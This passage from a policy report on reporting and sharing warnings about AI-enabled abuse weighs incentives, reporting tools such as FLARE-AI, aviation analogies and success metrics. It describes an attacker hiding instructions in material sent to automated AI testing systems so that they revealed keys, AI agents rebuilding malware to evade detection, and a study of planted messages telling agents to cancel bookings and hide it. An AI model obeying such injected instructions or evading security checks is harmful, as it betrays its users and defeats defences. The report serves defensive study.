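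Anthropic publishes totals for appeals and successful appeals alongside its bans, and the Digital Services Act requires online platforms to report how often they reverse a decision after a complaint. These figures are useful but easy to misread. Suppose a lab bans 10,000 accounts, 300 of the owners appeal and 30 of them win. The lab could say that only 0.3% of its bans were shown to be wrong, but 10% of the bans it reviewed were wrong. The other 9,700 owners may have been scammers who expected to lose an appeal, or innocent people who found it easier to open an account with another lab. To find out, the lab would have to recheck a random sample of all its bans, including those that nobody appealed.

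### Why small organizations report less and hear less

A large bank has staff whose job is to write up attacks and send the details to the right place. If someone steals a key from a three-person software firm, the firm has to take one of the three off the product to read logs, or hire an investigator. Reporting is a greater burden for the firm than for the bank, and the firm has less reason to expect an answer.

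It also receives fewer warnings, because it may lack the money for an exchange's membership fee, the software to read the indicators, or a sharing agreement with a lab. Curl's July pause similarly favored people with money, since it left reporting open to paying customers but not to a student, though it was a fair decision by an exhausted team.

The two problems reinforce each other. An exchange gets most of its information from its members, so if small firms don't report, its warnings will mostly describe attacks on big ones, and small firms will have even less reason to join. No one appears to have compared how often large and small organizations report AI abuse, so this is an inference from the costs of reporting and from how the exchanges work.

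### Why labs share too little

Even a well-staffed lab will often keep a useful warning to itself, and not necessarily out of carelessness or malice. In an invented example, a lab finds a group using its model to break into online shops. Preparing a warning that others can use would cost the lab $50,000 in investigators' and lawyers' time. The lab would gain only $10,000, because the group would be less likely to come back, while twenty other companies would each avoid losses of $20,000.

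For the lab: $10,000 − $50,000 = −$40,000

For everyone: $10,000 + (20 × $20,000) − $50,000 = $360,000

A lab that considers only its own finances will not send the warning, which leaves the companies together $360,000 worse off. The warning would be worth sending even if it helped only three of the 20. In this example, sharing is worthwhile for the companies as a group at any cost up to $410,000, but the lab will share voluntarily only if the cost is under $10,000.

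Reputation can make sharing more or less worthwhile for the lab. If news coverage made the lab look careless and cost it $30,000 in business, it would lose $70,000 by sharing. Some of that wouldn't be a loss to society, because the customers would presumably go to a competitor. But the lab may also want to look responsible to regulators and customers. If that were worth $80,000, the lab would come out $10,000 ahead even after the $70,000 loss, and would share.

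A lab gets this credit mainly for cases it publishes. A report on foreign spies brings headlines and invitations to speak to governments, while a phone call to warn a shop in Ohio brings neither. The wish to look responsible therefore gives labs more reason to act on famous cases than on ordinary fraud, and more reason to publish a good story months later than to send a quick, private warning.

Companies can do better by taking turns sharing warnings. If all 21 companies in the example shared one such warning a year, each would spend $50,000 and gain $410,000, for a net gain of $360,000. But a company that read the other 20 warnings and shared none would gain $400,000 and spend nothing. An exchange can prevent this by expelling members that never share. That might work among the big labs, but it would also exclude a dental clinic that badly needs the warnings and has none to contribute.

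### Ways to move the costs

A legal duty to warn, enforced by fines, would make it expensive for a lab to stay silent. The lab in the example saves $40,000 by staying silent, so the expected fine has to be larger than that. If the authorities discovered only one failure in ten, the fine would have to exceed $400,000. The main objection is that a duty can produce reports that nobody can use, like Amazon's reports of child abuse images.

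Lawmakers could instead let victims sue a lab that knew about a threat and failed to warn them. The lab would then bear some of the $400,000 in losses that it could have prevented. But a lab could avoid liability by not investigating, so this rule would penalize the labs that investigate most. A court could fix this by asking what the lab should have known, but that would encourage labs to read more private conversations and report more innocent people.

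The 20 other companies could each pay $2,000 to cover the lab's $40,000 shortfall and get $20,000 in return, but each would prefer the other 19 to pay. Curl is a discouraging example, since a huge number of companies depend on it. When Stenberg asked them in May 2026 to help pay for more developers, he added that he had "no illusions" about anything significant changing. A compulsory levy would solve this, but a government or industry body would then have to decide who pays and which reports to fund.

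Paying people who report problems worked well for curl for several years, at a little over $1,100 per confirmed vulnerability. But rewards can attract junk reports, and curl got them even though it paid only for real vulnerabilities, because false reports took almost no effort to send. The later flood of accurate reports came without any rewards, so money was only part of why people reported. Stenberg also considered charging for submissions, but rejected the idea because it would create payment disputes and put off some people with real findings. Rewards seem better suited to flaws than to abuse, where they would pay people to accuse one another, and it would be absurd to charge fraud victims for reporting fraud.

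Refunds for stolen keys are the most promising of these remedies because they move the cost to the company running the model, which can see a sudden jump in use before the customer does and can stop it. Google began letting customers set monthly spending limits for Gemini in March 2026, according to PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs* (2026). But limits help only if they work quickly. The developer who was charged $10,138 told The Register that he already had spending limits.

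The main objection is that customers who expect a refund may be careless with their keys, or run up a bill themselves and blame a thief. Google holds customers responsible for protecting their credentials, according to dev.ua's *Stolen Gemini API key turned $180 account into $82,000*. This is reasonable when someone posts a password online, but much less so when Google has told developers that a key is safe to publish.

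One compromise is to limit the customer's losses, as credit cards do. US law generally limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorized charges to $50, and the bank covers the rest. An AI company could cap a customer's bill after a theft at twice the usual monthly amount, so the Mexican firm would have owed about $360 instead of $82,000. In return, the customer would have to report the theft promptly and hand over any logs, which would give the AI company an abuse report along with the refund claim.

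## What reporting design would catch AI-enabled attacks earlier?

An attacker who uses AI can attack many targets in a few days, so a reporting system has to be fast. GTG-50020, the criminal who tricked an AI company's testing system into revealing several labs' keys, went on to attack about 30 more AI companies in about four days. According to Anthropic, the attacker found one path that worked and repeated it against every target with slight changes. A description of that path from an early victim could have helped every company not yet attacked.

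### How many companies could a warning have reached?

Anthropic hasn't published the time of each attack. If the pace was even, the attacker reached 7.5 companies a day (30 ÷ 4). The number still to come would then have been:

After 24 hours: 30 − 7.5 = 22.5

After 72 hours: 30 − 22.5 = 7.5

If the attacker worked through the list at an even pace, a warning after one day would have reached about 22 companies in time, and a warning after three days only about 7. The real pace may have been less even. If the attacker got through half the list on the first day, a warning at the end of that day could have helped at most 15.

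Even a fast report mostly protects later victims. In one ShinyHunters case, the attackers went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours. Few reports could have come in time to help that company. But another affiliate broke into a software provider and used that access to take data from about 200 of its customers. It also copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, belonging to over 40 companies, in about 34 hours. A warning halfway through might have let many of those companies cancel their tokens before the attackers used them.

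Time passes at several points between the first sign of an attack and a useful response:

1. Someone has to notice the sign. Software misses a lot: Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. The study covered problems in live services generally, not abuse in particular.
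2. Staff have to recognize it as an attack while they sort through many other alerts.
3. The sender has to work out whom to tell, and may need a manager's or lawyer's approval.
4. The recipient's staff have to read the report, check it and find a colleague who can act.
5. If other companies are at risk, the recipient has to pass the warning on.
6. Someone has to replace a key, block an address or call a customer.

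If each step took eight hours, the whole process would take two days, and half of GTG-50020's targets would have had no warning. At two hours a step, it would take 12 hours, and about 26 of the 30 targets could have been warned in time.

California normally allows 15 days to report a critical safety incident. GTG-50020 could have gone through its list almost four times in that period, so warnings to likely victims need a separate, much shorter deadline.

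### Which signals stay useful?

GTG-20006, Anthropic's name for the Russian espionage group behind the hotel WiFi attacks, had AI agents check whether security products had detected its malware. If one had, the agents modified and rebuilt the malware until it escaped detection. Each rebuild would have made the old file fingerprint useless for finding the new version. Some of the malware also froze security updates on the victim's computer, which would have kept new fingerprints from arriving.

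The group also used AI to register web domains and set up phishing servers, so those were easy to replace too. Its methods were probably harder to change. It got into email accounts mainly by abusing a legitimate sign-in process, then registered its own devices with the victim's organization to keep its access. A company that checked for unfamiliar devices after unusual sign-ins could have noticed this, whichever version of the malware the group was using.

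Nobody appears to have measured how long different signals last, so the lifetimes in this table are rough judgments from the cases.

| Signal | Probable useful life | Private data in the report | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| File fingerprint | Hours or days if the attacker rebuilds automatically | Almost none | Matches only exact copies |
| Web or network address | Days to months | Usually little | Attackers can switch to another |
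| Email address, phone number or user account | Until the attacker opens another | Identifies a person, possibly the wrong one | May be fake or stolen |
| Payment trail | Often weeks or longer | Names, amounts and sometimes victims' details | Mostly visible only to banks and exchanges |
| Description of behavior | Often months | None needed | Someone has to interpret it |

An account that has passed an identity check can still be easy to replace. GTG-50020 had software that opened accounts on exchanges and marketplaces, got past the identity checks and saved the accounts for later, so closing one would have hindered the attacker very little.

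Descriptions of behavior stay useful longest and expose the least private data, but a small firm can't load one into its security software as it could a list of addresses. A good first warning would therefore combine a short description with a few indicators and an instruction. If GTG-50020 used the same trick on the 30 companies as on its earlier victim, the warning could have said that someone was hiding instructions in material sent to automated AI testing systems, and that the systems were revealing their keys. It could also have included the attacker's network addresses and a request to replace those keys.

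*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) recommends that standardized reports avoid free text and use broad categories, so that readers can't easily identify the people or companies involved. This is good advice for a public database, but recipients who can act on a report need the full description. A company couldn't have worked out which system to check from "credential theft, AI sector".

### How FLARE-AI works

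After surveying existing forms, Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, a reporting tool meant to collect enough detail for the recipient without exhausting the reporter.

1. **Early classification.** The form opens with three yes-or-no questions. Has the problem already caused harm? Could someone with bad intent use it? Does it involve child sexual abuse material? A "yes" to the question about abuse material ends the normal process and directs the reporter to specialized authorities.
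2. **Conditional questions.** The answers about harm and intent determine whether the report concerns a real-world incident, a security incident, a vulnerability or a hazard. Reporters then see only the relevant questions. For example, questions about an attacker appear only when malicious use is plausible.
3. **Details.** The form has up to 30 fields, but only six are required. When a reporter selects a product, links to the company's policies appear. An optional session identifier can help a lab find the conversation in its logs.
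4. **A machine-readable report.** The software puts the answers in a standard format, JSON, that other programs can process. It can also convert the report for recipients such as CERT, which have their own formats.
5. **Optional delivery.** Reporters can download the file and send it themselves, or choose from dozens of developers, agencies, coordinators and databases. If they have named a model, the software suggests its developer and other relevant recipients. Recipients can send status updates back.

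Martin would answer "yes" to the questions about harm and bad intent, and "no" to the one about abuse material. He would then have to identify the AI system. Researchers who tried an early version complained that some fields had no "unknown" option, and the team added one. But if he chose "unknown", the software couldn't use the model's name to decide which labs should get the report, so he would have to pick them himself. He would still be better off than before, because he could send the trading site's address to all of them at once.

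Testing so far has been limited. Between June and August 2025, security researchers used prototypes of the form to report real flaws they had already found. They pointed out confusing terms and asked for a way to explain the files they attached. The tests showed that experienced people could use the form and improve it, but not whether more people will report problems or labs will respond faster. Longpre and colleagues leave those questions for future research, and nobody appears to have tested the form with fraud victims.

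Some problems remain even if the form is easy to use. Researchers warned that many similar reports, each with a slightly different prompt, could flood recipients, and suggested using software to compare the reports' meaning. Small developers may not have the staff to connect their systems. FLARE-AI also doesn't produce the formal reports that regulators require, so a lab with a legal duty to report would still have to file separately.

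### One place to send reports

FLARE-AI is a partial step toward a single intake point, where people could send any report of AI abuse and have someone else route it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by the state's governor, recommends sharing reports with agencies that have the relevant expertise and combining mandatory reports from developers with voluntary reports from users. CISA already accepts both mandatory and voluntary reports of computer attacks, which suggests that the arrangement is practical, though not that it would catch AI abuse sooner.

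An intake point could slow reports down if its staff had to check each one before forwarding it. Software could instead send web addresses and file fingerprints immediately to companies able to search for them, labeled as unconfirmed, while staff reviewed anything that named a person before it went out. The site's address in Martin's report would then go out within minutes, and the name on the receiving bank account would follow after someone had read his complaint.

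### What aviation can teach

The best-known model for reporting near misses is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation regulator. Pilots, air traffic controllers and crew members voluntarily submit confidential reports. Each record combines standard categories, such as weather and visibility, with a written account, according to *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026). US aviation reporting also offers limited immunity from penalties, so a pilot who strays from the assigned altitude has a reason to report it.

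For aviation, the EU combines mandatory and voluntary reporting, requires the removal of identifying details and restricts punishment of people who report. *Beyond Predictable Paths* argues that this shows a duty to report can coexist with protection for reporters. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) credits US aviation databases with a major role in improving safety standards. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted near-miss system for AI.

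GTG-50020 tried more than a dozen ways to get into an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed. A near-miss report describing those attempts would have been useful to other labs with unreleased models, but a law that covers only incidents that cause actual harm wouldn't require one.

The comparison with aviation has limits. Pilots, airlines and regulators all want to prevent crashes, and Bommasani and colleagues note that reporting works best when everyone shares an interest in it. A lab, however, may lose customers to a rival if it admits that its safeguards nearly failed. Even mandatory systems can miss many events, as some evidence on vaccine reactions shows. Criminals could also use a lab's report to plan attacks, a risk that is much smaller with reports of near misses in aviation. A near-miss system for abuse would therefore have to protect the technical details as well as the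 reporter's identity.

Aviation also separates the airlines, the regulator and the accident investigators. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that without this separation, companies tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicize them. An investigation that takes months can establish why earlier warnings didn't lead to action, though it won't stop the current attack. In the Hugging Face case, an investigator with the legal power to demand records could have examined the early warnings that METR and Redwood Research didn't review. The argument for such an investigator rests mainly on experience in other industries, since nobody has tried one for AI.

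### Replies and warnings to victims

There seems to be no research on whether replies lead people to report AI abuse more often. Replies can still help an investigation, as Hugging Face's answer to OpenAI did. An automatic thank-you would not have helped. If Martin wrote to a lab, the most useful reply would be a question, such as whether he still had the website's address.

A legal duty to notify victims would have a more direct effect. California already requires companies to tell people about certain breaches of their data, and has expanded that law several times. Labs could have a similar duty when a user's prompts name a target and contain credible evidence of an attack in progress. The threshold could be much lower than for a police referral because mistakes do less harm. For example, if the intruder turns out to be a security tester, the company may lose an hour reading its logs.

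The ShinyHunters intrusions show that warning the first target isn't always enough. If the lab told only the software provider, the provider's 200 affected customers would depend on it to pass the warning on, and it might wait for its lawyers. A good rule would set deadlines for the lab to warn the provider and for the provider to warn its customers. It would also let the lab contact the customers directly if the provider didn't respond.

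### Can AI help people report?

A chatbot could help someone fill in a form, but it could also lead them to the wrong answer. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 450 people in Germany. Each person saw a mock social media feed with 12 posts, two of them illegal under German law, and had to choose the correct legal category when reporting a post. One group had no AI help, another saw a single AI suggestion with a reason, and a third saw AI arguments for and against several categories. For each person with AI help, the AI was by design right about one illegal post and wrong about the other.

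| AI help | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One suggestion | 86.7% | 46.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 82.0% | 74.0% |

The difference when the AI was right could be due to chance. Taking the figures at face value, a simple calculation shows which design produces more correct reports overall. If *x* is the share of cases in which the AI is wrong, the two designs perform equally well when:

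86.7 − 40.7*x* = 82.0 − 8.0*x*

*x* ≈ 0.14

The arguments do better if the AI is wrong more than about one time in seven. They also take longer, with a median of 236 seconds when the AI was right, compared with 204 seconds for a single suggestion.

Neither kind of help improved people's written explanations of why a post was illegal. This matters for fraud, where the details are usually more useful to a lab than the legal category. Sekwenz and colleagues suggest prompting people for missing information instead. For Martin, that could mean asking for the web address, the date of the transfer and the phone number Elena used.

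AI agents can also report what they find. In *When AI Finds Hidden Messages, Does It Report?*, Guey, Jahangir and colleagues (2026) gave four models simulated office tasks, such as checking a reservation. Some records contained a message telling another AI to do something harmful, such as cancel the booking and hide the change. When the message was in plain text and nobody had asked for reports, the models told the user about a message to another AI in 16 of 128 sessions. After the researchers added the sentence "Tell me if you encounter messages addressed to other AI agents", the models did so in 127 of 128 sessions.

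The instruction was less effective when a simple cipher hid the harmful message. Notices rose from none to 70 of 128 sessions, or about 55 percentage points, compared with about 53 points for harmless messages. Results varied widely by model. GPT-5.6 Sol reported every harmful message when asked, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported 4 of 32, largely because its provider's filters interrupted most of those sessions.

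These were simulations with fictional records, but the instruction takes almost no effort to try. An agent told to report planted instructions might have warned the first AI company tricked by GTG-50020, although a person would still have had to read the notice and tell the other targets.

### How experts rank information sharing

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked experts which projects would most improve AI security. Information sharing came second in importance and sixth in cost-effectiveness. At a workshop, 14 people from industry, government and civil society rated possible projects from 1 to 5. The researchers converted these ratings to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, so a 5 counted ten times as much as a 4. Seven other experts estimated the effort each project would take, and the researchers counted similar efforts already under way. They then calculated:

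Cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The two rankings belong to different projects, which the researchers later combined under one heading.

| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Government intelligence for labs | 46.75 | 0.14 |
| Better organizations for sharing, such as an AI-ISAC | 37.89 | 0.08 |
| Recommended protocols for reporting AI security incidents | 32.50 | 0.59 |

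Giving labs government intelligence ranked second in importance, and writing reporting protocols ranked sixth in cost-effectiveness. Creating a new sharing organization scored about one-seventh as high as the protocols on cost-effectiveness, partly because of the effort involved and the number of existing projects. This supports agreeing on what a report should contain before building another institution to receive it.

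The exact ranks are sensitive to small changes in the ratings. With 14 raters, one person changing a 5 to a 4 would lower a project's average by 6.4 points, enough to move government intelligence from second place to fifth. The experts were also considering the security of AI systems and of the companies that build them, so their ranking offers little guidance on how to help fraud victims.

### The main objections

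A lab's software has to examine many innocent people's conversations to recognize an attacker's behavior. Sidhu and colleagues note that removing names from logs doesn't always prevent someone from working out whose they are. Searching for one reported web address is much less intrusive, because staff need to look only at conversations that contain it. Labs could make this the normal response to an outside tip and reserve broad searches for serious threats. They would miss some abusers as a result, but that is acceptable because most conversations would stay unread.

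A central database of unfixed flaws and current investigations would attract attackers. One ShinyHunters affiliate appeared to scrape bug bounty submissions for information about its targets, and claimed to have collected bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies it had broken into and extorted. An exchange therefore can't assume that everyone who files or reads reports is honest.

FLARE-AI reduces this risk by not keeping reports on its own servers by default. But a system that stores nothing can't link reports from three banks about the same website. One compromise would be to keep only web addresses and similar indicators in the central store, delete them after a few months, and leave the full reports with their recipients. Gekker and colleagues also recommend strong security for the store itself, since a leak could leave members worse off than if they had shared nothing.

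Sekwenz and colleagues acknowledge that making reports easier to file could overwhelm the people who read them. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that administering and reviewing mandatory cyber incident reports will cost CISA billions of dollars over ten years. They recommend starting with a narrow set of harms and widening it later. For AI abuse, the first stage could cover attacks in progress and scams with a working website or phone number. Reviewers shouldn't just discard duplicates, because 20 reports of one website in a day are a good reason to look at it first.

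A warning to 30 companies may well reach the attacker, who can then destroy evidence or change tactics. But at GTG-50020's average pace, each day without a warning would expose seven or eight more companies. Investigators could delay a public announcement and still warn likely targets privately. If they also needed to delay the private warning, a named official should have to approve the delay for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours at a time.

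### Measures of success

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) lists five criteria for AI incident reporting: an official channel, a legal duty, coverage of near misses, formal arrangements for sharing, and published records of how the authorities handled specific cases. These criteria are sensible, but a system could meet all five and still warn every victim a week late, so its operators would also need to publish results, such as how quickly they warn victims.

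| Measure | How to calculate it | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Median hours from the first recorded sign to the first warning to a target, plus the time for the slowest 10% | Staff may record the first sign late |
| Targets reached in time | Targets warned before the attack, divided by all known targets | Some targets remain unknown |
| Useful warnings | Warnings that helped the recipient find or stop something, divided by all warnings | A company may improve its defenses without finding an attacker |
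| Small organizations | Their share of timely warnings, compared with their share of known targets | Small organizations may not know they were attacked |
| Returning offenders | Days before another lab recognizes someone who has moved there | Offenders whom no lab recognizes don't appear |

Assuming the attacks came at an even pace, a warning after 24 hours would have reached 75% of GTG-50020's targets in time, and a warning after 72 hours would have reached 25%. If an exchange raised the share of targets it warned in time from 25% to 75% across many attacks, that would be good evidence of improvement, provided the attacks hadn't become slower.

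An exchange could run drills to find weaknesses before a real attack. It could send its members a harmless test address, place a matching entry in the logs of volunteers, and count how many found it within a day. It could run the drill on a Saturday night, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face started on a Saturday.

The exchange could test whether a new design causes an improvement by introducing it to a randomly chosen half of its members and comparing the two halves after six months. Members with the new system might pass warnings to the others, which would make the design's effect look smaller than it was. Assigning whole industries or regions to each group would reduce this problem, but a clear result would require more members.
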